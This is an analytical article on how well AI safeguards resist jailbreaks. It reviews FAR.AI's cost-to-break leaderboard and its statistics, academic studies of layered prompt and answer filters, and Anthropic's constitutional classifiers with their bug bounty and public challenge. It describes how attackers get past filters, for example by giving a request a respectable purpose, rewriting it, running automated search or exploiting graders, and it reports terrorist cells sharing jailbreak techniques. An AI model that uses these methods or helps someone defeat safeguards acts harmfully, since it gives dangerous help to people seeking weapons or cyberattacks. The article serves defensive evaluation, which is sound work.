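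The dollar figures depend heavily on the method used to estimate them. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, gives $24 as the cost of breaking Grok in the cyber domain, while the sequential estimate is $206. The post also describes the gap between models as more than a hundredfold, but this compares Grok's $58 average with a limit from the sequential method. When both figures come from the sequential method, the gap is at least 69 to 139 times for Grok, depending on the domain, and at least 24 to 46 times for Gemini. The gap is still large, and the models stayed in the same order when Timm and colleagues varied their assumptions.

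The estimates cover only the charge for using the model, not labour or the cost of replacing banned accounts, and they assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tool. They are also based on random search, so someone with the red-teamer's experience would pay much less to break Grok or Gemini. The metric works well for ranking models but is a weak measure of safety, because a sum like $14,200 that might deter a lone amateur would hardly deter a successful ransomware gang.

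### What zero successes prove

Finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random draws does not show that none exists. If a share *p* of all combinations were universal jailbreaks, the chance of missing them in every draw would be (1 − *p*)<sup>1000</sup>. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − *p*)<sup>1000</sup> = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/1000</sup> ≈ 0.003, or 0.3 per cent.

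By the statistical rule of three, the bound after *n* trials with no successes is about 3/*n*. A bound of 0.3 per cent still allows for 300,000 working combinations in a pool of 100 million, and this pool is larger. If only 10,000 combinations worked, a search of this size would find none about nine times out of ten.

The $14,200 figure is the same bound converted to dollars. If at most 0.3 per cent of combinations work, an attacker has to try at least 333 on average. Timm and colleagues present the result as the minimum an attacker would have to spend, with 95 per cent confidence, but it is a lower limit on the average cost. At a true rate of 0.3 per cent, an attacker would have about a one-in-four chance of success within the first 100 combinations, for less than a third of that amount.

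The same $14,200 appears for Grok and Gemini in biology. It reflects the limit of what the search could measure, so it provides little information about any particular model. For example, readers can't use it to rank Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol, or to show that either resists biological attacks better than Grok.

The bound also applies only to combinations drawn in the same way. The same kind of calculation for Gemini, with 18 successes in 1,000 random draws, would put the true rate below 3 per cent, yet 46 per cent of the expert's combinations worked. The bound is looser for any single starting technique, because each got about 43 random draws, and no successes in 43 rules out only rates above about 7 per cent. The expert's 500 failures against Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are useful additional evidence, but they can't be used to set a bound for experts in general, because one person chose all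 the combinations under a rule that spread them evenly.

The bound applies even less to an adaptive expert, whose attempts build on earlier refusals and so are not independent draws with a fixed success rate. The expert can also use techniques that are not among the 67. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks because running them at this scale would cost too much, but they acknowledge that these attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models, where static attacks stop making progress.

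Other evidence suggests that this omission matters. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that in Cisco's tests without product filters, even the Claude models became several times easier to break once the attacker could adapt. Filters do not stop every expert. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the work of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Davies describes finding and reporting attacks on OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 and on Anthropic's classifiers. AISI also found universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 Sol, which FAR.AI's search had missed. Gleave estimates that a determined expert would need weeks to break an OpenAI or Anthropic model.

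The zeros also leave out narrow jailbreaks. An attack that worked on half of a domain's requests would not count as universal, but it could still give someone an answer they needed.

### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

FAR.AI turned the test into a proposed requirement, the Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0. A model meets it if no known or easily discovered combination of the listed techniques can reliably get usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. FAR.AI calls the standard a floor because it omits adaptive attacks and many kinds of harm, so a pass proves little. A failure is much more informative, because one universal jailbreak is enough to show a weakness and the standard covers only attacks that other developers already stop with defences they have described publicly.

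The standard is a reasonable way to set a minimum, but it doesn't limit over-refusal, so a developer could meet it by blocking almost everything in the five domains. That may be tolerable in biology, where most customers ask few specialised questions. Gleave doubts that it could work in the cyber domain, because malicious code can closely resemble ordinary systems programming and AI developers earn much of their revenue from coding tools.

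Timm and colleagues recommend several layers to reach the floor, including independent filters on prompts and answers and monitors on the model's reasoning and internal activity. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that if he could have only one layer, he would choose a monitor that reads the conversation, and would make the model reason before it answers. He said FAR.AI can usually jailbreak the model but finds it very hard to stop the model from writing down in its reasoning what it is about to do. He was more cautious about probes, because several defences that read the same internal activity may fail together.

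Other researchers also want a common measure. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research organisation GovAI, argues that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them across models.

FAR.AI showed the companies an unredacted version of its report before publication. Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, responded that the results "should not be interpreted as a comprehensive assessment" of Gemini's safety, because jailbreaks differ in severity. His objection has some merit for chemistry and explosives, where the expert reviewers disagreed about some of the technical requests. But when FAR.AI asked Gemini to classify all 360 requests, Gemini labelled each one harmful or refused to process it. Michael Aciman, an Anthropic spokesperson, attributed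 Claude's result to sustained investment in safeguards. OpenAI and SpaceXAI did not respond to a journalist's request for comment.

FAR.AI promised to add new models as companies release them, but by early December 2026 it did not appear to have published results for any successors to these four. A tracker from the AI safety company Gray Swan covers newer models. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, Gray Swan's tracker found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. Its tests differ from FAR.AI's, so it can't show whether Google or SpaceXAI has closed the gap that FAR.AI measured.

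### Whether attackers move to the weakest model

FAR.AI argues for a shared minimum standard of security because attackers can try another model when one refuses, so everyone's security depends on the least protected frontier model within reach. This argument holds only if attackers are willing to switch and the least protected model is capable enough to be worth switching to.

There is some evidence that attackers use several models. ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant* describes research by Antonia Juelich at the University of Cambridge, who found that factions of the Nigerian terrorist group Boko Haram use leading AI systems to prepare, carry out and review attacks. They have used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek, and cells have trained one another in jailbreaking. In HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*,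 Juelich calls for tests against groups that "share methods, switch accounts and keep coming back". A static test of one model at a time does not closely resemble that threat.

Open-weight models have the weakest safeguards, but Boko Haram used mostly closed ones, as Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes. Attackers evidently care about convenience, familiarity or quality as well as weak safeguards.

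FAR.AI left open-weight models out of the first leaderboard while it worked out a fair standard for them. Gleave says his team tries to break each leading open-weight model when it comes out and has always succeeded within a few hours. University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be ‘used at scale’* (2026) reports a joint study with FAR.AI in which researchers defeated the built-in safeguards of all 21 open-weight models they tested. Timm and colleagues used a jailbroken copy of the open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write many of the leaderboard's forbidden requests, and they built the grader's checklists of harmful details from its answers. An open-weight model had therefore already supplied the kind of information that FAR.AI was trying to extract from the closed ones, although FAR.AI did not check whether that information was accurate.

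If Google and SpaceXAI matched the best safeguards, the weakest point would move to open-weight models, as Gleave accepts. The improvement would gain time until open-weight models caught up. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the best open-weight models trail the closed frontier by four to seven months in cyber capability, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. DeepSeek-V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by trying a few more times. The estimate covers only cyber capability, and AISI does not assume that open-weight models will match, on the same schedule, the larger jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

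An attacker who switches models may also lose some capability. The security company F5's *AI Insights August 2026* (2026) ranked Fable 5 first for both security and capability, so an attacker who gave up on it would have to use a less capable model. Strong safeguards on the leading model therefore protect against the harms that only that model can help with. They do much less against harms that a model from the previous year could already help with, because an attacker can get that help from an open-weight model.

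## Academic experiments on combining defences in layers

Timm and colleagues attacked finished products from the outside, so they could not measure how much each safeguard contributed. Academic researchers can measure this because they build their own defences from openly available parts and can add or remove layers. Their experiments help show how much protection a second or third layer adds.

### The arithmetic of layers

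A harmful request gets through a layered defence only if every layer misses it. For three layers,

P(all miss) = P(layer 1 misses) × P(layer 2 misses, given that layer 1 missed) × P(layer 3 misses, given that layers 1 and 2 missed).

Suppose a system has three layers, each of which misses 10 per cent of harmful requests when tested alone. If the misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent, of harmful requests get through all three. In practice, whatever gets a request past one layer may also get it past another. If half of the requests that pass the first layer also pass the second, and half of those pass the third, then 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 2.5 per cent, get through. The second and third layers still stop three quarters of what the first missed, but 25 times as many harmful requests get through as when the misses are independent. Testing each layer alone would not reveal the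 difference, because each could miss 10 per cent in either case.

False positives also add up, since any one layer can block a harmless request. If three independent layers each block 1 per cent of harmless requests, together they block 1 − 0.99<sup>3</sup>, or about 3 per cent. If all three block the same harmless requests, the total stays at 1 per cent. A developer would therefore like layers that miss different harmful requests but block the same harmless ones. These aims conflict, because layers that work in different ways are likely to differ in both kinds of mistake.

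For two layers, a single number can describe the overlap. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula. Let *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> be the two miss rates, and let *ρ* be the correlation between the misses, which is 0 when they are independent. Then

joint miss rate = *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + *ρ*√(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)).

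If two layers each miss 10 per cent of attacks, their joint miss rate is 1 per cent plus *ρ* times 9 per cent, where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. If half of the attacks that pass the first layer also pass the second, the joint miss rate is 5 per cent and *ρ* is about 0.44.

### How far real layers overlap

An overlap of one half is realistic for two layers of the same kind. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested layers that check what an AI agent is about to do, such as deleting a database, and stop it if the action is dangerous. The test used 1,119 labelled actions, of which the layers should have blocked 560. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5 per cent of those 560. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed the same 1.1 per cent. In fact, both missed 5.2 per cent, or 29 actions, about half of what either missed alone.

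Yang also paired a judge with a list of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the text. The rules alone missed 13.4 per cent, more than either judge, but the pair missed 1.3 per cent, close to the 1.4 per cent expected if their misses were independent. Adding the rules helped more than adding a second judge, despite their lower accuracy, because they made different mistakes from the judge. Improving one layer did not necessarily improve the combined defence. An extra pack of rules cut the rule layer's miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that any combination of three judges had let through.

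The rules' advantage over another judge depended on the scoring. Yang took each of the four possible trios of judges, added either the rules or a fourth judge, and counted the newly caught actions. If an action referred to a human counts as missed, the rules caught 86 across the four trios and a fourth judge caught 22. If a referral counts as caught, the totals are 31 and 21.

These were static tests of agent actions, not jailbreaks, and an attacker who knew the rules could write an action that matched none of them. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9 per cent of the dangerous actions in a set of cases from areas they did not target. The study is good evidence that layers of different kinds can fail separately on ordinary cases, and OpenAI trains some of its layers separately so that their errors differ. However, the study did not test whether layers would still fail separately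 against someone looking for a way past both.

Alotaibi and Ahmed did test adaptive attacks. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an older open model with weak safety training, and used 100 harmful requests. An automated search then looked for prompts to defeat each safeguard, based on how that safeguard worked. With such attacks, two layers may fail on the same request but not on the same prompt, because the attacker can use a different prompt to get the forbidden answer past each layer, and neither prompt would pass both. The formula above applies only when both layers see the same prompt, so Alotaibi and Ahmed measured three things separately: whether attacks got answers to the same requests past each layer, whether pairs of layers missed the same prompts, and how often attacks succeeded against the combined layers.

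The layers often failed on the same requests. When the researchers ran the same attack twice with no safeguards, the two sets of successes also overlapped, with a correlation of 0.62, because some forbidden answers are easier to extract than others. None of the 21 pairs of safeguards had a correlation clearly above that level. A developer therefore cannot assume that two layers that fail together share a design flaw, since the requests may just be hard to defend against.

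Most of the seven layers added little. Without safeguards, the attack succeeded 74 per cent of the time. A guard model, a language model trained to classify prompts and answers, cut this to 3 per cent on its own. A method that compares answers to slightly altered copies of the prompt cut it to 65 per cent, and the other five made no clear difference. One of those five, a probe on the model's internal activity, would correctly rank a harmful prompt against a harmless one 93 per cent of the time. It still blocked none of the attack prompts, because the attack's search had moved them into the range that the probe treated as harmless. The guard model's miss rate rose to 19 per cent against a different automated attack with a thirtieth of the search budget.

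Alotaibi and Ahmed's results on harmless requests show that adding up false-positive rates from separate tests can mislead. They had set the adjustable layers to block 1 per cent of a collection of general instructions. On their harmless test requests, however, measurements of the individual layers implied that the stack would refuse 60 per cent, and the assembled stack refused 83 per cent. A false-positive rate holds only for the kind of harmless request used to measure it, and layers that alter a prompt can change how later layers treat that prompt. The small, older models tested are a poor guide to the size of these effects in a commercial product, but both problems could arise in any stack.

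### Combining filters before and after the model

The most detailed comparison of combinations is *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, published in September 2026 by Jiale Luo and Eric Han of the National University of Singapore. They began with 19 attacks and 15 defences. The defences filter the prompt, add text to it, such as a reminder to behave safely, or filter the answer. After preliminary tests, Luo and Han kept five attacks from different families.

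The researchers counted a forbidden request as answered if any attempt succeeded within a fixed limit of 5 to 80 attempts, depending on the attack. This is a stricter test of a defence than an average over attempts. They then calculated how much each defence reduced each attack's success rate and averaged the reductions. A cut from 50 to 10 per cent, for example, counted as an 80 per cent reduction. To measure the effect on harmless use, they compared the quality of answers to ordinary instructions with and without the defence.

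| Defence | Average reduction in attack success | Change in answer quality |
|---|---:|---:|
| Best single prompt filter | 79.9% | −9.6% |
| Two prompt filters | 82.3% | −7.0% |
| Two answer filters | 83.7% | −7.4% |
| Those two prompt filters and two answer filters | 94.6% | −7.8% |
| The same four, a safety reminder and a third answer filter | 97.4% | −9.2% |
| Strongest combination tested | 98.2% | −14.3% |

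Luo and Han measured reductions in attack success on two older models, Vicuna and GPT-3.5, and measured quality on Llama 3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o. Adding answer filters to the two prompt filters cut the remaining attack success from 17.7 to 5.4 per cent of its original level and reduced quality by less than one further percentage point. If the stages had worked independently, roughly 3 per cent would have remained. The strongest combination gave 3.6 points more protection than the four filters but lost almost twice as much quality.

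The full results also show that overlap depends on the attack. Two of the answer filters, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, can be compared on Vicuna by converting the published rates back into counts:

| Attack | Successes with no filter | With Llama Guard 3 | With WildGuard | With both | Expected with both if independent |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Text found by automated search on Vicuna and Llama 2 | 238 of 300 | 24 | 25 | 13 | 2.5 |
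| Rewriting by a language model | 239 of 400 | 64 | 53 | 15 | 14 |

Against the rewriting attack, the filters missed attacks almost independently. Against the other attack, about half of the successes that one filter missed also got past the other. Some of that overlap may come from errors by the grader, which agreed with human labels on 90 per cent of a sample of answers from defended models. If the grader wrongly marks a harmless answer as a success, both filters will correctly let it through, and it will count as a shared miss.

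Luo and Han found that adding two answer filters to two prompt filters made almost no difference against one attack that disguises the request. On Vicuna, the attack got answers to 19 of the 100 forbidden requests with the prompt filters alone and to 20 with both kinds of filter. Adding the safety reminder and a third answer filter brought this down to 5. The reminder was weak when used alone, with an average reduction of only 18.1 per cent, so a layer's individual score was again a poor guide to its value in combination with others.

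Luo and Han checked whether the results carried over by trying three combinations on two newer small models with 200 mostly different forbidden requests. They measured false positives on 250 harmless prompts close to the boundary of what models should refuse. Neither model refused any of these prompts without the added defences.

| Combination | Highest success rate of any attack, GPT-5.4 mini | Highest success rate of any attack, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Harmless prompts blocked |
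|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No added defence | 74% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Two small prompt filters | 21.5% | 57% | 1.2% |
| Two prompt filters and two answer filters | 1% | 13% | 7.2–8.0% |
| Five filters and a safety reminder | 0% | 16.5% | 7.6–8.0% |

The larger stacks were much safer but blocked about six times as many borderline harmless prompts as the two small filters. Luo and Han note that many of these refusals involved extreme cases, such as a request for a fictional character's credit card details. The larger stacks barely reduced answer quality on ordinary instructions, so most users might not notice the extra refusals. Someone who often asks sensitive professional questions probably would.

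The study supports using several filters at more than one stage against known single-prompt attacks. It does not show how well these defences would work against adaptive attackers, because Luo and Han chose the attacks for their success against undefended models and did not redesign them to beat each defence. They also left out the leading models, whose built-in safeguards had cut attack success to almost zero in pilot runs. Because they picked the best defences at each stage before combining stages, they could have discarded two mediocre layers that would have worked well together.

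### Cheap filters

Some organisations cannot afford to run several extra language models. Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, tested five defences that require no retraining:

- an input filter that looks for suspicious keywords and patterns;
- a system prompt with explicit safety rules;
- a search for similarity to known attacks;
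- voting among several answers to the same prompt;
- a review of the answer by another language model.

One experiment tested each defence separately on six open models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, using 74 long, elaborate prompts. The input filter did worst, with attacks succeeding about 42 per cent of the time on Llama 3.2 3B. The answer review did best, with success rates of zero on two models and about 9.5 per cent on Llama 3.2 1B. One of the zeros, for Qwen3 4B, is uninformative because that model had not completed any responses in the earlier test without defences.

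Jaiswal and colleagues conclude that light filters stop straightforward attacks but that long, reasoning-heavy prompts get past them. The second claim has better support than the first. The researchers tested the undefended models with simpler prompts and the defences with harder ones, so the results do not show how much any defence helped. For example, 1 of 73 prompts jailbroke DeepSeek-R1 1.5B without a defence, while more than a tenth of the harder prompts did so with voting switched on. The prompts were static, and the study included no harmless requests, so it cannot show how much over-refusal each defence caused.

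In Jaiswal and colleagues' experiment, a separate model, DeepSeek-R1, reviewed the answers, so the review was an external filter at the output stage. Its success is therefore not evidence, as they suggest, that a model's own refusals work better than external filters. The results also do not show that filtering prompts is a bad idea in itself, because their input filter probably performed poorly as a result of matching keywords, which cannot recognise a harmful purpose in ordinary language. In Luo and Han's tests, WildGuard, a trained language model, reduced attack success by 79.9 per cent when it read prompts alone and by 70.8 per cent when it read them together with answers.

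In *Security Assessment and Mitigation Strategies for Large Language Models*, Onitiju and Vakilinia (2026) combined methods that need little computation into one detector. In the first part of their study, they sent 2,000 static attack prompts to each of five models. They collected prompts from online communities and research papers and wrote variations on them. Success rates ranged from 11.9 per cent for Llama 2 70B to 29.8 per cent for the much newer Gemini 2.5 Pro, so more capable models were not necessarily safer.

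They then built a four-layer detector that checks the prompt before it reaches the model. The first three layers screen for known patterns, compare the prompt's meaning with that of known attacks, and run a classifier for abusive text. The fourth updates the others as new attacks appear, so it is not a separate barrier. The detector caught an average of 83 per cent of attacks across six categories, from 94 per cent for role-play to 68 per cent for social engineering. It took about 15 milliseconds on an ordinary laptop.

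Onitiju and Vakilinia did test the detector on harmless prompts, and it wrongly flagged about 5 per cent of the 400 they used. The rate was 12 per cent for prompts about role-playing games but only 2 per cent for those asking for code. Even 5 per cent is a lot when attacks are rare. If 1 prompt in 1,000 were an attack, then out of 100,000 prompts the detector would catch 83 of the 100 attacks and also flag about 5,000 harmless prompts. More than 98 per cent of the prompts it flagged would be harmless. A detector like this could sensibly pass flagged prompts to a more careful check, but blocking them all would be hard to justify.

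Onitiju and Vakilinia report results only for the detector as a whole, so the study does not show how much the layers help one another. They also do not report how often attacks succeeded with the detector in front of a model. If the detector and Gemini 2.5 Pro failed independently, about 5 per cent of attacks would succeed (17 per cent of 29.8 per cent). If every prompt that fooled the detector also fooled the model, about 17 per cent would. The researchers tuned the detector on prompts from the same collection as the test prompts, so it would probably do worse against new attacks, and it has not been tested against an adaptive one.

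### Altering the prompt

A defence can also change the prompt instead of judging it. *AlcaTRAz* (Reš, Kaška and colleagues, September 2026) inserts punctuation at selected points in the user's prompt before the model reads it. Many jailbreaks depend on exact wording or structure, whereas a model can usually still understand an ordinary question with a few stray symbols in it. An evolutionary search chose the insertion points by generating candidate rules, keeping those that made attacks less successful, and combining and altering them over 105 rounds.

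Reš and colleagues tested the resulting rule on 33 open-weight models with 22 types of attack and 1,120 harmful requests. A language model graded every answer from 0 (no help) to 10 (complete help). The researchers used the same scale to check whether the models still answered 1,120 ordinary questions from Quora. They also compared the rule with three existing defences. RA-LLM randomly deletes parts of the prompt, which disrupts jailbreaks more easily than ordinary questions. Goal Prioritization instructs the model to put safety before helpfulness. Llama Guard classifies prompts and answers.

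| Defence | Attack answers scored 8–10 | Mean score on harmless questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 49.8% | 8.62 |
| AlcaTRAz | 26.9% | 8.35 |
| RA-LLM | 52.7% | 8.28 |
| Goal Prioritization | 54.8% | 5.70 |
| Llama Guard | 6.0% | 1.10 |

AlcaTRAz almost halved the share of highly harmful answers while barely worsening answers to ordinary questions. RA-LLM and Goal Prioritization lowered the average harm score but not the share of answers at the top of the scale.

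The Llama Guard result looks anomalous. A score of 1.10 means that the models answered almost no ordinary questions, whereas Luo and Han found that Llama Guard 3 reduced answer quality by only 4.1 per cent. Reš and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds or implementation may have caused the low score. Their main finding is that AlcaTRAz offered the best balance of safety and usefulness in 73.4 per cent of model-attack combinations, but the Llama Guard anomaly makes this a poor guide to how AlcaTRAz compares with a well-configured classifier.

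The harmless questions were short and factual, so the experiment did not test computer code or structured documents, where extra punctuation could do more damage. The same language model guided the search and graded the final results, which may have favoured rules suited to that model's grading. All the attacks were static, but an attacker who knew the rule could search for prompts that still work against it. One of the static attacks, based on automated search, still had a median harm score of 8 after the defence.

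Reš and colleagues do not claim that AlcaTRAz defends against such an attacker, and they recommend it only as one layer among several. They did not test it in combination with other layers, so how well it would work with them is unknown. A classifier placed after it would receive an altered prompt, which could make the classifier more or less accurate.

### Locating the stage that fails

*Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses* (Dhahbi and Thimmaraju, 2026) proposes a Four-Checkpoint Framework for finding which layer a developer with a limited budget should strengthen. The framework divides safeguards by whether they examine the request or the answer, and by whether they look for suspicious wording or a harmful purpose. The researchers designed 13 ways of disguising a request, each aimed at one of the four checkpoints. They applied them to 81 harmful requests and sent 3,312 static,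 single-turn prompts in total to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Their grader scored each answer from 0 for a full refusal to 3 for full compliance. The attacks achieved full compliance 22.6 per cent of the time. The weighted success rate, which also gives one-third credit for a partial leak and two-thirds credit for an answer containing most of the requested information, was 52.7 per cent. The table gives the weighted rate for each checkpoint.

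| Target of the disguise | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None (plain request) | 7% | 7% | 21% |
| Wording of the request | 10% | 8% | 22% |
| Purpose of the request | 62% | 45% | 72% |
| Wording of the answer | 87% | 51% | 78% |
| Purpose of the answer | 82% | 80% | 78% |

Disguising the words of a request hardly helped, and two of the three methods did slightly worse than the plain request, apparently because the models treated odd spelling or broken-up text as a sign of bad intent. Giving the request a respectable purpose worked far better. These results fit Jaiswal and colleagues' finding about keyword filters, and they suggest that another layer that examines wording would add little protection to these models.

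Dhahbi and Thimmaraju's experiment cannot establish their further conclusion that defences at the output stage are the weakest, because they tested the models from the outside and could not see which safeguard had acted or whether a separate output filter existed. They present the checkpoints as a useful abstraction rather than a description of the real systems. The disguises aimed at the answer also included a respectable purpose for the request, so the higher rates in the lower rows partly reflect the combined effect of two disguises.

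The grader knew the general category of harm but did not see the original request, even though Xu and colleagues define a jailbreak by comparing the answer with that request. Some of the disguised prompts resemble questions that a security trainer or investigator might ask, so the grader could easily have counted a reasonable answer as a leak. The study also included no harmless requests, so it did not measure over-refusal. The results are useful evidence that respectable framing changes how these three models respond, but a developer would need to record each layer's decisions to learn which layer had failed.

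### Attacks designed for the layers

Most of the evidence so far comes from attacks that predate the defence. *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), a study by FAR.AI with AISI, found that a layered pipeline that stopped conventional attacks failed against attacks designed for its layers. The researchers built the pipeline from open models and did not generate the extensive training data that Anthropic uses for its constitutional classifiers. The test favoured the defence in one respect, because it allowed the filters to block up to 15 per cent of harmless requests, far more than a commercial product could tolerate.

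McKenzie and colleagues recommend that developers hide which layer blocked a request by making every refusal look the same and take the same time. But a legitimate user whose request is blocked by mistake also gets no explanation, so a developer who follows this advice needs another way for users to report false positives.

They also advise companies to keep the models they use as filters strictly separate from any that the public can obtain. Luo and Han's recommended combinations, as published, don't meet this condition because their filters are all publicly available models.

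More broadly, they recommend testing the assembled system with attacks designed to get through several layers. Of the academic studies above, only Alotaibi and Ahmed's did this. In every comparison precise enough to show which rate was higher, attacks succeeded against the assembled stack more often than they had estimated from testing its layers one at a time.

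## Anthropic's constitutional classifiers

Most of the academic experiments left out adaptive attacks, but Anthropic has paid people to try them on its own filters. It calls these filters constitutional classifiers because it trains them using a constitution, a written list of what the model may and may not discuss. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) introduced the first version, which combines an input classifier with an output classifier.

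### Training from a written list

The published example constitution deals with chemical weapons. Its forbidden part covers acquiring, producing and weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals. The permitted part is much longer and includes school chemistry, common medicines and water purification. It also includes harmful subjects outside chemistry, such as counterfeiting, because these classifiers cover only chemical weapons and leave everything else to the model's training.

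A version of Claude with no refusal training then writes requests on every topic in the list, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Another language model removes any accidental refusals. Anthropic creates more examples by translating and paraphrasing these and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. It adds a pool of ordinary harmless text from contractors and trains a language model to separate forbidden from permitted content.

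To cover a new danger, Anthropic can edit the list and generate new examples, without collecting and labelling real conversations. Without examples generated from the permitted part of the list, the classifiers caught far fewer attacks at the same rate of false alarms, probably because they had learned too little about harmless requests that resemble forbidden ones.

The input classifier also learns to block attempts to set up a code between the user and the model, because the output classifier might not recognise a coded answer.

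### Stopping an answer midway

Users expect to see an answer as the model writes it, so the output classifier cannot wait for the end. It gives a new score after every token, which is a word or part of a word. After token *t*, the score is

*p*<sub>t</sub> = P(the complete answer is harmful, given its first *t* tokens).

If *p*<sub>t</sub> rises above a set threshold, the system stops the answer there.

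Each training answer has a single label, harmful or harmless, and the classifier learns to predict that label at every point in the answer from the text so far. When the classifier is in use, one high score ends the answer, even if the rest would have been harmless. To reflect this, Sharma and colleagues gradually replace the current score, *p*<sub>t</sub>, with the highest score so far during training.

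Stopping an answer midway cannot take back text that the user has already seen. To measure how often harmful information got through this way, Sharma and colleagues cut each blocked answer at the point where the classifier would have stopped it. In 117 of about 10,000 attacks, or 1.17 per cent, the shortened answer still contained harmful information. During testing, a fault in the surrounding software also let users see up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, and one participant appeared to have found a universal jailbreak because of it.

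### Why the prototype was too strict to deploy

Anthropic tested a prototype through a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. It invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part. They could earn up to $15,000 for one jailbreak that got the model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate from usage logs that the participants spent 4,720 hours on the task (90 per cent confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

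None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. Nine contained answers to more than six questions at that level. The participants who submitted the best reports mostly exploited the grader, either by rewording a question until it looked innocent or by obtaining very long answers that happened to include enough items from its checklist.

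Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set the goal as a single universal jailbreak, because one that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal a worrying gap. Sharma and colleagues chose that goal because making a weapon takes many steps, and they illustrate the point with a simple model. Someone with an unguarded model completes each step with a probability of 0.95. Someone who does as well as the best participant gets full detail for 60 per cent of the steps and half the detail for the rest, and half the detail gives only an even chance of completing a step. The average chance per step is

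0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77.

An attacker's chance of completing *N* steps, relative to that of someone with an unguarded model, is then (0.77/0.95)<sup>*N*</sup>, or about one eighth for ten steps. For 50 steps, Sharma and colleagues put the typical reduction at about 100,000-fold. That estimate deserves little weight, because the calculation does not account for attackers retrying a failed step or finding a missing detail elsewhere. The ten-step figure supports Willison's concern, since partial jailbreaks remain fairly useful for short projects.

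The prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer site. A filter that blocks this much traffic can stop jailbreaks much more easily than a usable one can, so the private test is weak evidence about any system that Anthropic could have deployed.

Anthropic then lengthened the permitted list, reset the thresholds, trained on more varied examples and built the classifiers from a smaller model. When the classifiers covered the same range of weapons topics as before, refusals fell to about 1.74 per cent of traffic. The lower figure in Anthropic's announcements, a rise of 0.38 percentage points, comes from classifiers that covered only chemical weapons. In the sample of 5,000 conversations, that rise amounts to 19 extra refusals, too few to be statistically significant. These classifiers added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model. Nearly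 all of the added cost came from processing prompts, because the average exchange had about 19,300 tokens of input and only 600 of output.

The extra refusals mainly affected people asking about chemistry. In a set of ordinary chemistry conversations, Claude itself refused 3.6 per cent and the classifiers blocked another 3.4 per cent. That 3.4-point rise was about nine times the average. On a set of very difficult chemistry questions, the false-positive rate was 26 per cent.

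The classifiers still gave considerable protection. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, 10,000 static, synthetic attacks succeeded 86 per cent of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and 4.4 per cent of the time with the classifiers. Sharma and colleagues had discarded any attacks that failed to get harmful answers from a model with no refusal training, which helps to explain the high success rate without the classifiers.

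They also measured what each layer of the prototype contributed, using a sample of prompts from the private test:

| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---:|
| Model with no refusal training | about 16% |
| Model with refusal training | about 14% |
| The same, with the input classifier | 2% |
| The same, with both classifiers | 0.5% |

The output classifier stopped three quarters of the attacks that got past the input classifier, so it was well worth having. The sample understates the value of refusal training, which looks almost useless here because the participants wrote these prompts to get past a model trained to refuse.

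### The public challenge

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by the classifiers. Participants tried to get the model to answer eight questions about chemical weapons, and had to succeed on each question to reach the next. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. The company explained in its May 2025 safeguards report that the 339 are the people who got past the classifiers and obtained an answer to the first question.

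Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four entrants, one of them a team of two, passed them on the sixth and seventh days. Anthropic judged that one had used a universal jailbreak. A second was borderline, because the entrant had to supply parts of the last answer and alter the jailbreak for some other questions. The other two got detailed answers to all eight questions, but their methods did not meet the contest's definition of universal.

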